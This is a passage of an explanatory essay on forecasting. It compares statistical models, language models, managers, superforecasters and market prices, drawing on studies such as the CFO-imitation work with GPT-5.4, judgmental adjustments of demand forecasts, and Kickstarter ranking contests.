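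Even so, an average C of 0.17 is too low for the person to match the model. With the experts' other averages (G = 0.68, Re = 0.74 and Rs = 0.83), C would have to be about 0.23. This is a rough calculation, because the values differ widely between tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that experts were no more accurate than novices overall, although they were more consistent once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks. They warn that G·Re only estimates the model's accuracy, which researchers can properly test only on new cases.

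Many of those tasks were laboratory exercises with students. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviewed only realistic tasks and left out studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy, since working professionals seldom get any. The model was more accurate than the person it imitated in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. For business tasks it was 0.02, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

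The table shows business tasks in which the judges were experienced people. The judges' own correlations come from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013).

| Judges | What they predicted | Judges' correlation with outcome | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | advertising sales at Time magazine | 0.75 | +0.07 |
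| 43 bank loan officers | bankruptcy of large companies | 0.51 | +0.03 |
| 38 professional share analysts | share returns | 0.12 | +0.03 |
| 16 insurance agency managers | success of life insurance salesmen | 0.13 | −0.08 |

The study of Time's advertising is the closest to an executive's forecast of company sales. The judges forecast well, and formulas copying them would have done slightly better. But the judges worked from 42 written cases with five cues each and could not, for example, telephone an advertiser. This design removes most of the private knowledge that could have given them a high C.

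The formula, then, is about as good as an experienced business person. This is a modest result, but it weakens the claim that experience cannot be reduced to a few weights.

### Imitating finance chiefs with a language model

A regression can imitate only someone who has made many similar judgements, while a language model can start from a description of the person. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to imitate the finance chiefs who answer the Duke survey.

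The researchers took 6,075 answers that finance chiefs of 1,218 listed companies gave between 2002 and 2025, each rating the executive's optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. For every answer, they prompted the model to play that executive on that date. The prompt gave the executive's name and job title, and details of the company such as its industry, sales, number of employees and credit rating. The model could also search the web. If the executive had answered before, the prompt listed up to 12 answers from the previous three years, their average, and the model's own earlier attempts to predict them. The researchers ran each prompt three times, got similar results, and averaged them.

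The model's answers explained 27% of the variation in the executives' answers. They still helped predict an executive's answer after the researchers allowed for the executive's usual optimism, the general mood among finance chiefs that quarter, and the executive's answer in the previous quarter. So the model was doing more than repeating old answers.

The 27% is the share explained after a straight-line adjustment, though, which requires the real answers. The model's unadjusted answers were much less accurate. The averages, spreads and slope in the paper imply a root-mean-square error of about 17.0 points, compared with 17.6 for always answering 60, the executives' average. The model's skill score against that constant answer is therefore only about 0.07, although nobody could have known the average in 2002.

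The average hides large differences between executives with a record and those without one. The last column of the table is calculated the same way, but excludes any difference between the model's average answer and the executives' average answer, which would lower the scores.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Answers imitated | Variation explained | Skill score at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% | −0.20 |
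| One to three | 2,236 | 33% | 0.19 |
| More than three | 1,602 | 49% | 0.43 |

The model imitated executives fairly well when they had given more than three earlier answers, but a constant prediction would have been better than the model for those answering for the first time.

The researchers tested how much past answers mattered by removing parts of the prompt for the same 3,594 cases. Company details and web search together explained 10% of the variation, the executive's past answers alone explained 31%, and the full prompt explained 38%. Most of the success therefore came from knowing how the executive had answered before. The researchers do not report how well the natural baseline, an average of those past answers, would have done. If a company builds a digital replica of a board member who has no record of past opinions, the replica will mostly imitate a typical executive.

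The model also made executives look more alike than they are. Within a quarter, its answers varied about 25% less than the real ones. The gap was 74% for first-time respondents but only 10% for those who had answered before. Researchers had already found that language models tend to give a group's most typical opinion and miss the differences within it. A board that consulted ten such replicas would hear less disagreement than from ten executives.

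Over time, the model made the opposite error and exaggerated changes in mood. Its average answer each quarter swung about 40% more than the executives' did, though it still followed theirs well. A survey of consumers and a survey of professional forecasters together explained 32% of the movement in finance chiefs' average optimism, and adding the model's average raised this to 72%.

The model was nearly as good at imitating executives' optimism about their own companies, explaining 24% of the variation. But it explained only 7% of the variation in their expected revenue growth over the next year. For executives who had also answered in the previous quarter, the model's revenue answers had no statistically significant relationship with the executives' actual answers. Expected revenue growth is the most useful of the three for running a company, and it depends most on what only the company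 knows. Graham and colleagues say that a model cannot fully recover private information such as pending orders, cost pressures and changes of strategy, which would be part of C in the lens model.

### Guards against look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a model on events whose outcomes were already in its training data or search results. GPT-5.4's training data includes text written long after most of these surveys, so Graham and colleagues took several precautions against this bias.

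The researchers instructed the model to use only information from before each survey. This does not remove later events from the model's training data, so they checked whether the instruction worked using the survey of early 2020. They set the cut-off for that survey at 14 February, just before the pandemic reached the American economy. The model's optimism did not fall in that quarter, and neither did the executives'. This is reassuring, but it covers only one quarter, and the prompt also told the model to stay close to each executive's earlier answers, which would have partly hidden any fall.

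The stronger protection is that Duke never publishes individual responses and its contract with OpenAI bars the company from training on the survey data, so the model could not have learned the answers themselves. Knowing what happened next would not necessarily have helped either, because the task was to predict what executives said. A model that used its knowledge of the pandemic would have given more pessimistic answers for February 2020 than the executives did.

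Information could still have leaked indirectly, because the survey's quarterly reports are public and the training data may have included descriptions of how finance chiefs as a group felt at the time. That could help the model get the general mood right, but it would not explain how the model also told executives apart within the same quarter. Leaks through search are unlikely to account for the result, because Gemma 4, a Google model that the researchers ran without web search, explained 26% of the variation. Gemma's training data could still contain later events. Graham and colleagues say they cannot rule out indirect contamination, and suggest using models trained only on text from before each survey, or predicting future surveys before the answers come in.

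The paper tests only how well the model predicted the executives' answers, so these precautions don't show whether the answers were right. Earlier studies of the Duke survey found that finance chiefs' forecast ranges for share prices were far too narrow, and a model that imitated them perfectly would have given equally narrow ranges.

### Working out what chief executives want

Imitating decisions is harder than imitating survey answers, because a decision also depends on what the executive is trying to achieve. HEC Lausanne's *Predicting the unpredictable* (2026) describes how Boris Nikolov and two other finance researchers have tried to infer chief executives' aims from their companies' investment and financing. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the goal that would best explain them, to several decades of data on listed American companies.

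The researchers found that chief executives care a lot about profits but invest more than would maximise them. Nikolov's explanation is that they like to expand their companies, because their pay rises with company size.

Over-investment could also come from optimism. An executive who wants only profit but overestimates demand will build too many factories, and the accounts will look the same. American business owners make optimistic sales forecasts, so this is a serious alternative explanation. To tell greed from optimism, researchers would need the executives' private forecasts as well as their decisions. HEC Lausanne gives no figures for how well the method predicts decisions it was not trained on.

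### Copying a biased executive

Nikolov hopes that boards will use the method to correct executives' biases, but a model that simply copies an executive's judgement would preserve those biases. If an owner's forecasts are always 16% too high, a formula fitted to those forecasts will be too. The lens model equation does not capture this error because it uses correlations, which don't change when every forecast rises by the same percentage. A model's forecasts can therefore correlate better with outcomes than the judge's do, across many studies, and still be much too optimistic.

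A model that imitates an executive removes only the inconsistency in their judgement, so it helps most when inconsistency is the main source of error. That is apparently not the case for the Italian companies that report sales forecasts to the Bank of Italy, because unavoidable surprises and slow reactions to news account for nearly all of the variance in their errors. A model that imitates these managers would react just as slowly, while a formula fitted to actual sales would not have to.

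Consistency can do harm when a person weights the cues the wrong way round, which makes G negative. With G = −0.2 and the other values as in the example where C is 0, the person's correlation with the outcome is −0.08 and the model's is −0.12. The person does less badly because their lapses weaken the effect of the wrong weights. Armstrong's example is academic reviewers who are biased against surprising findings. Their inconsistency gives such findings their best chance of publication.

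Armstrong therefore recommends fitting models to outcomes wherever good records of outcomes exist. Such records exist for sales, profits and recessions, so a company has little reason to predict these by copying its chief executive. Copying makes more sense for judgements that nobody can score, such as which of several unfinished products to abandon. But the company then has to assume that the executive's judgement is sound, and Camerer's advice to use such models without outcome data depends on the same assumption.

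A model that copies someone's judgement can also reveal their biases. In a study that Armstrong describes, fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent in their first week in hospital. Their predictions rose with how suspicious a patient seemed (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with actual assaults (−0.03). Writing the rule down lets others challenge or test it, which is difficult with a gut feeling.

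For some purposes the bias is worth keeping. Companies' investment tends to follow what their executives expect, even when the executives are wrong, so a central bank that wants to predict what companies will do next year needs those expectations, mistakes included. Graham and colleagues suggest that policymakers could ask simulated finance chiefs how they would respond to a recession. A rival planning a price cut would also want to know how the real executive would react, even if that reaction would be a mistake.

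A board that wants to replace its chief executive has the opposite need, and the copy would not stay accurate anyway. Graham and colleagues expect their model would become less accurate if finance chiefs stopped answering the survey, because an executive's recent views are the best information about their current ones.

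## What managers add to a model's forecast

A model that copies an executive's judgement leaves out anything the executive knows that is not among the model's inputs. To keep this knowledge, a company can collect separate forecasts from the executive and a statistical model, then combine them. This works best if the executive knows something relevant that the model does not.

### Half model, half manager

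In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) looked for knowledge that managers add to a model's forecast. They compared managers' forecasts at five companies with those of a simple statistical model that used each company's database. *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products* describes some of these managers as buyers who predicted how well clothes in a catalogue would sell.

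Researchers isolated managers' intuition by removing from each manager's forecast the part that could be predicted from the model's forecast. Suppose that when the model predicts sales of 500 coats, a buyer usually says 520. If the buyer says 620 for one coat, the extra 100 is intuition. This intuition is useful if coats with a positive extra tend to sell better than the model predicts.

Managers and models were about equally accurate overall, according to a review by Feddersen (2024) in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, but the managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. This corresponds to a C of about 0.5 in the lens model (0.5² = 0.25), far above the average of 0.17 for experts in earlier studies, perhaps because the managers were buyers working with real products rather than a list of cues.

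Combining the model's forecast with the manager's beat either one alone in all five companies. The combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from roughly 56% to 65%. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a simple average of the two forecasts, which needs no statistics.

The models were simple, however, so some of the intuition may have been ordinary information missing from the database. If buyers knew that red coats sell well, a model that included colour would have accounted for that too. The 25% therefore shows what managers added to those models, and they would probably add less to a richer model.

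### Why averaging helps

Averaging two forecasts can help even when neither is based on special knowledge, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If one forecast is 40, the other is 60 and the outcome is 50, each is wrong by 10 but their average is exactly right.

Suppose a manager and a model both make unbiased forecasts, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their two forecasts has errors with a standard deviation of 10 × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2).

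| Correlation between the two sets of errors | Standard deviation of the average's errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 7.1 |

Averaging two forecasts reduces error only slightly when both forecasters make nearly the same mistakes, so the second forecaster's difference from the first matters more than its skill. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study of company earnings in which averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the typical error by 0.6%, averaging two statistical methods reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging analysts with a statistical method reduced it by 5.2%. The same arithmetic applies when one forecaster is a language model, as in teams of people and AI that judge new ventures.

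Averaging can also reduce accuracy if one forecaster is much worse than the other. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better forecaster only when the standard deviation of the worse one's errors is less than about 1.7 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times. Averaging does not remove bias either. If a manager's forecasts are 16% too high and the model's are unbiased, the average will be 8% too high.

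Across 30 comparisons that Armstrong found, forecasts averaged with equal weights had 12.5% less error, on average, than the typical individual forecast. An average can never have a larger absolute error than the typical forecast in it, so beating the best one is a harder test, and the average did so only sometimes. It succeeded when managers of performing-arts events forecast attendance at 15 events after seeing a statistical model's forecasts. The managers' error was 34.8%, worse than the model's 31.2%, but the simple average of the two had an error of only 28.9%, because the managers knew something useful and gave it too much weight.

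### When planners change the software's forecast

At most companies, software produces a forecast for each product, and staff then change the ones they disagree with instead of averaging them with their own. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied this at makers of drugs, food and household products, and at a retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the software's forecasts for the next month, or the next week at the retailer, and agreed on final figures. They changed more than 12,000 of the software's forecasts.

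The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, leaving out the most extreme cases.

| Change | Forecasts changed | Software's error | Error after the change | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers lowered the forecast | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
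| Retailer lowered the forecast | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

Staff usually made forecasts more accurate when they lowered them and less accurate when they raised them. The manufacturers' lowered forecasts are the best evidence that staff had useful information, since they were much more accurate than both the software's forecasts and the no-change forecast. At the retailer, the no-change forecast was more accurate than either the software's or the staff's, so some of the apparent benefit of lowering forecasts there came from correcting poor software forecasts. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the companies had tuned its software to forecast as well as it could.

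The error measure exaggerates the difference between raising and lowering forecasts. If a product sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is 200% too high, but no forecast can be more than 100% too low, so the measure gives more weight to over-forecasting. A few badly mistaken increases also raise the manufacturers' average error. Their median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6% after increases, so a typical increase did no harm.

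Counting how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction avoids both problems, and the contrast remains. At the manufacturers, 34% of increases and 28% of cuts went the wrong way, so the forecast would have been more accurate if staff had left it alone. At the retailer, 51% of increases and 21% of cuts went the wrong way. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) interpret this as a general bias towards optimism in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the published version of the study. The retailer's planners also often confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock. If running out costs more than having some left over, it may be sensible to order more than an accurate forecast would predict.

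Managers' large changes to the forecast were more often in the right direction than their small ones. The retailer's smaller increases were right only 36% of the time, worse than chance, while its larger ones were right 61% of the time. Fildes and colleagues suggest that people make big changes when they have solid information and small ones when they have only a hunch.

### Correcting the corrections

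Fildes and colleagues tested the half-and-half rule on later data they had held back. The staff had already seen the software's forecast, so the rule halves each change they made to it. If the software forecasts 100 and the staff forecast 140, the company uses 120.

Halving the manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but using the model's forecasts unchanged would have lowered it to 32.3%. Halving the downward adjustments raised the average error at both the manufacturers and the retailer, because most of them were already too small. Blattberg and Hoch's rule therefore does not work well for forecasts that people have made by adjusting the model's.

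A formula that learned separate weights for increases and cuts did better. At the retailer, it lowered the error from 47.7% to 27.4% for increases and from 23.6% to 18.9% for cuts. It barely improved the manufacturers' cuts, because their staff had judged those almost perfectly. The formula still needs the staff's opinion as an input, but the learned weights determine how much that opinion affects the forecast.

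Newer studies also find mixed results from managers' changes. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Feddersen describes a 2021 case study of a British drug company in which large cuts helped and increases, especially small ones, did harm on average. The size of the benefit varied a lot between companies, both in *Forecast value added in demand planning* and in the earlier studies.

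People seem to help most where the model has little useful data. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports a study in which managers could override a model's decisions about stocking parts. They overrode it more often for new parts and those with volatile demand, and those overrides improved the decisions. An older comparison that Feddersen cites found that experienced warehouse planners did no better than a statistical method when demand was steady, but did better when demand varied a lot.

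### An apparent contradiction

*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) studied a drug company whose Dutch headquarters sent software forecasts to about 50 local managers in 35 countries. Managers whose forecasts were closer to the software's had smaller errors. In most markets, managers who departed 10% further from the software's forecasts had errors about 8% larger.

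This does not show that the departures caused the errors, because Franses and Legerstee compared managers across different markets and did not compare each manager's error with the software's error for the same products. In a market where sales are volatile, the software will forecast poorly, and managers will have more reason to depart from it and will also make large errors. Fildes and colleagues compared the errors before and after each change, so their finding that large changes are more often right is the stronger evidence.

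The Dutch company's data show that many managers were not reacting to news. About 90% of their forecasts differed from the software's, and the size of the difference depended about three times as much on the managers' earlier differences from the software as on the software's recent errors. In a survey of 42 of these managers, 22 said they did not use the software's forecast at all. Those who ignored it were also more likely to forecast sales above the software's figure.

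### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that formulas usually predict better than clinicians, described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. A formula might accurately predict whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but a forecaster who learns that this person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula and predict that they will stay at home.

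The broken-leg example works because the injury is almost decisive, too rare for anyone to have fitted a weight to it, and missing from the formula. A planner who hears that a supplier's factory has burned down has the same kind of information. But a planner who raises a forecast because of a sales promotion that the software already includes is counting the promotion twice.

People see broken legs far more often than they occur. Broken legs are rare by definition, yet staff at the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the software's forecasts. Such frequent changes can make forecasts less accurate overall, even if staff handle the real cases well. In a made-up example, 10 forecasts in 100 involve a real broken leg, and correcting them cuts the error on each from 50 units to 10. In the other 90, staff act on hunches, which raises the error on each from 10 units to 15. The hunches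 add 450 units of error in total, more than the 400 that the corrections remove.

| What staff change | Average error over 100 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Only the 10 real cases | 10 |
| All 100 | 14.5 |

People sometimes change a model's forecast unnecessarily because they see patterns in random ups and downs. The forecasting textbook OTexts, in *Judgmental adjustments*, therefore advises against correcting for a pattern the model seems to have missed, and recommends changes only when there is important extra information. People also act on weak information. In an experiment Feddersen describes, participants kept acting on rumours about future sales that were right only 62.5% of the time and did not indicate how large the change would be.

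Planners also change forecasts for social reasons. A change shows colleagues that somebody has checked the forecast, and makes it feel like the planner's own. Feedback does not always stop harmful changes. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment in which people kept making them even though a screen showed that the changes were losing them money.

### Is a market turn a broken leg?

Turning points are rare, and the past sales used to fit a company's model may not include a recession. But a turning point is a broken-leg case only if the executive also knows a nearly decisive fact about it that the model lacks.

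Executives sometimes have such a fact once a downturn has begun. If a government orders restaurants to close, the head of a catering company knows at once that last month's sales are no guide to next month's, while a formula that uses only past sales will be slow to adjust. But the closure is public, so a model given the news could use it too. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues) accepts that people can be very valuable when sudden change makes a model's fixed weights obsolete, but calls judgement a "double-edged sword" because people are also prone to bias.

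Before a downturn begins, there is rarely a decisive fact that shows it is coming. High interest rates, falling orders and nervous customers all raise the chance of a recession, but models can include them, and growth often continues after they appear. The 98% of chief executives who were preparing for a recession in autumn 2022 had good reasons for concern, but they did not have a decisive fact that a model would have missed.

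Laboratory evidence also suggests that people are not naturally quick to notice a turn. In one experiment described by Feddersen, business and doctoral students forecast invented series whose level sometimes shifted. They detected the shifts more slowly than exponential smoothing did, and they also extrapolated from random noise. In another study, people overreacted to new figures when conditions were stable and underreacted when they were unstable, which would make a recession harder to spot. Students may not behave like executives, and invented series leave no room for inside information, so these experiments test only whether people can detect a turn from the data.

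Professional economists have done better. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared four prominent forecasters who adjusted their models of the American economy with three models run without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate. More often than not, they were also more accurate than unadjusted forecasts from the same model, although the economists clearly tended to adjust too much. These results cover forecasts of the economy in general, not turning points specifically.

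### From planners to chief executives

Nearly everyone in these company studies was a planner, buyer or product manager who forecast many similar items a short time ahead. At the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied, the forecasters said that senior managers did not alter their final figures. The studies therefore did not test chief executives' judgement, and whether the results apply to chief executives depends on what they know and how they learn.

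Chief executives should do better in one respect, because they know about large, decisive and secret events, such as a merger, a factory closure or a price cut that the company will announce next month. A model of the company's sales would not include these events, and Fildes and colleagues' results suggest that large adjustments made for solid reasons are the most likely to improve a forecast. However, much of this knowledge concerns the company's own plans, so the chief executive could also enter it into the model.

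Chief executives are worse placed than planners in other respects. A planner sees the next month whether a change was right, while a chief executive may wait years and face only a few comparable cases. Chief executives also have more reason to be optimistic about plans they chose themselves, and fewer colleagues who will tell them they are wrong. Their knowledge may also be less useful. Feddersen cites a 1988 study in which knowing the particular products made forecasts clearly more accurate, but knowing only the industry did not. The head of a large company usually knows the industry better than the individual products.

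For many of a chief executive's largest decisions, such as whether to enter a new country, there may be no statistical forecast to change. Companies usually do have forecasts for sales, costs and cash, and they can test a chief executive's changes to these as Fildes and colleagues tested planners' changes. To do this, a company needs to record the model's forecast, the chief executive's figure and the reason for the difference before the result comes in. If a chief executive reviewed monthly forecasts for ten divisions, two years would provide up to 240 cases, enough to see whether the changes helped and whether increases did worse than cuts. Companies seldom keep such records even for planners. Three of the four companies Fildes and colleagues studied had software with a space for notes, but when the researchers asked, the planners could not explain past changes from their notes.

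## Language models against managers

Managers improve a statistical model's forecasts when they know something that is not in its data. When a manager and a language model read the same information, the result depends on which judges it better. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public to prepay for products that do not yet exist.

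The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarised each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out names and the amount raised so far. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, 19 language models, 346 managers and three investors predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before they knew the results.

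### 870 comparisons

Ranking 30 projects at once is difficult, so each model compared them two at a time. It judged all 435 pairs twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time in case it favoured whichever came first. Each project appeared in 58 of the 870 comparisons, and its number of wins determined its rank.

The managers came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They divided the same 870 comparisons between them, each judging three pairs. Their choices were combined into one ranking, so nobody knows how well any single manager would have done. The investors were students or recent graduates of an MBA programme who had worked in fields such as venture capital and consulting. Each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, to prevent them from consulting an AI.

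The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is calculated from *d*, the number of places by which each project is out, and *n*, the number of projects:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose someone ranks five projects A, B, C, D, E and the real order is B, C, A, D, E. A is two places out, and B and C are one place out each, so the squared differences sum to 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Eight of the ten possible pairs are in the right order.

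| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, jointly | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily arise by chance, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor clearly did better than guessing. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063).

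Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and a company would have had to choose one without knowing which would do best. The average correlation for the 19 models was 0.51, which is a fairer guide to what the company could have expected and still slightly above the best investor's. The choice of model mattered a lot, as GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, apart from the small GPT-5 Nano, while Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom despite doing well on most standard tests. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 other projects and no human participants, the scores were a little lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the best.

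### A simple rule for Kickstarter

The study compares the forecasters with chance but not with a simple baseline, such as one based on the type of product, which the amounts raised suggest. Thirteen of the projects were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight that raised the most were all physical. A rule that ranked every physical product above all the software, and ordered projects at random within each group, would on average have put about 69% of the pairs in the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.54.

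The rule does better than the best investor and about as well as the average model. The comparison favors the rule because the rule was derived from the results, and it would need to be tested on other projects. Still, the models' training data probably included a great deal about which kinds of project succeed on Kickstarter, and many of the managers may never have used the site, so part of the gap between them may reflect knowledge of Kickstarter. Gemini's 79% suggests that it also found differences between individual gadgets.

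The managers did much better at picking winners than at ranking. The 30 projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the two most successful accounted for 78% of the money raised by the top five. Anyone who put those two in their top five would score at least 78% on the last measure in the table. The managers' joint ranking scored 85%, while the best investor missed some of the biggest successes. An investor limited to five projects would have done better following the managers than following the best investor, but the measure depends so much on two projects that it is a weak guide to skill.

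### Adding people to the best model

Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining the rankings of all the people, all the models, or both groups together also did worse than Gemini alone. The only pair that beat Gemini was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain could be due to chance.

Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person who checks a better forecaster's work makes it worse. But they tested only simple ways of combining human and model forecasts after both had been made. People may do better if they work with a model while forming their opinions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment with 991 people in which help from the older model GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

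A weaker model can also improve a stronger forecast if past results determine how much weight each gets. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined four language models with forecasts from betting markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best single model's squared error was about 25% larger than that of the existing forecasts. Yet when the sources were combined using weights learned from earlier questions, the error was 3.35% lower than that of the existing forecasts. The possible gain roughly halved when the models saw the existing forecast before making their own. A company that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore ask for it before telling the model what the executive thinks.

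### From pitches to a chief executive's decisions

The Kickstarter contest resembles one part of an executive's work, the first screening of many proposals. Csaszar and colleagues suggest using models for this screening, for example to sort possible acquisitions or research projects.

Most big decisions differ from this test in ways that would help the executive. Both sides were given only the summaries, whereas an executive deciding on a new product has talked to the engineers and knows which of them tend to promise too much. The results also came within weeks and depended on the public, whereas the success of an acquisition depends partly on how well the buyer runs the company afterwards, and rivals may respond to it. Somebody also has to think of the options before anyone can rank them. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the view that strategy under Knightian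 uncertainty depends on forming new theories.

The managers also worked under poor conditions. They earned $7.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and only five of them could win a bonus. The consent form also described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which may have led some to guess what other participants would choose. A chief executive with a large investment at stake would presumably try harder, but the three investors competed for a $400 prize and all still had a lower rank correlation than the average model.

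The contest's main limitation as a test of whether executives foresee turns in the market is that it measured only the order of the projects. All 30 were raising money at about the same time, so if consumers had suddenly stopped spending in November 2025, every project might have raised half as much, and the order could have stayed the same. Someone could therefore win the contest without being able to forecast the economy.

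### A simulated car company

Koury's defence of maverick chief executives relies on an earlier contest, which did include sudden shocks. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes it as a game, played by 344 people between February and July 2024, that simulated the decisions of a car company's chief executive. It used real data on past prices, car sales and disruptions such as Covid. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than the human players on profitability and market share, but after unpredictable shocks it was dismissed sooner than they were.

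The losing players, whom Koury calls human chief executives, were people playing that role. One of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game. The designers of any simulation decide which choices succeed, so a player can do well by working out the rules. Csaszar and colleagues make this objection to a newer study by Allen and McDonald (2026), in which language models also beat people at simulated strategy decisions.

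GPT-4o's dismissals are weak evidence that people have foresight. If nobody could have predicted the shocks, the people who lasted longer must have reacted better or kept more in reserve, which is useful but isn't foresight. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4o several times since 2024, and later models may not share its weakness.

### Against expert forecasters

Larger, more recent contests compare language models with people chosen for their forecasting skill. Some of the questions are about economics and business, but few of the forecasters run companies.

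On ForecastBench, the best models caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, sooner than the organisers had predicted. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected that language models would draw level with superforecasters in November 2026, give or take about a year. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them.

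Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, including American economic statistics and share prices. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 systems ahead of the superforecasters on these questions, based on early results. Such questions suit a machine because answering them well depends on looking up a long record and working out how often something has happened. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on events. On those questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters, and Cassi's lead was too small to be reliable.

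The institute has announced a new round with the superforecasters for autumn 2026, to replace their forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that a one-off exercise does not let them discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, as they normally do.

The forecasting platform Metaculus lets its professionals do some of this. In the contest described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which ran from January to April 2026, ten of them had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. For a yes-or-no question, the contest compared the two sides like this:

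professionals' lead = 100 × ln(probability the professionals gave to what happened ÷ probability the bots gave to it)

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by an average of 20 points, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. In spring 2026, their average lead over 99 questions was 1.25 points, equivalent to 50.6% against 50%, which could be chance (p = 0.247). Most of the best bots used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6. By the summer contest, the lead had almost vanished.

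These were team results. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. A company that relies on one model with a simple prompt should therefore expect worse forecasts than the bot team's.

### Against market prices

A company can often get a forecast without hiring an expert or running a model. Betting markets such as Polymarket give probabilities for many events, and futures prices imply probabilities for the next interest-rate decision. Market prices are therefore a useful baseline that is hard to beat.

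ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on questions from prediction platforms, so it is hard to tell how much they add. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), calculates that submitting the price unchanged would score about 71 on ForecastBench's scale, where always answering 50% scores 50. The organisers' own models did worse, scoring 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

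On 11 August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than the copier. Cassi's system scored about 77 and the superforecasters about 76. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a newer price, from the day the forecasts were due. None reliably beat that price after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have results, so the evidence that experts beat the price is also thin on this benchmark.

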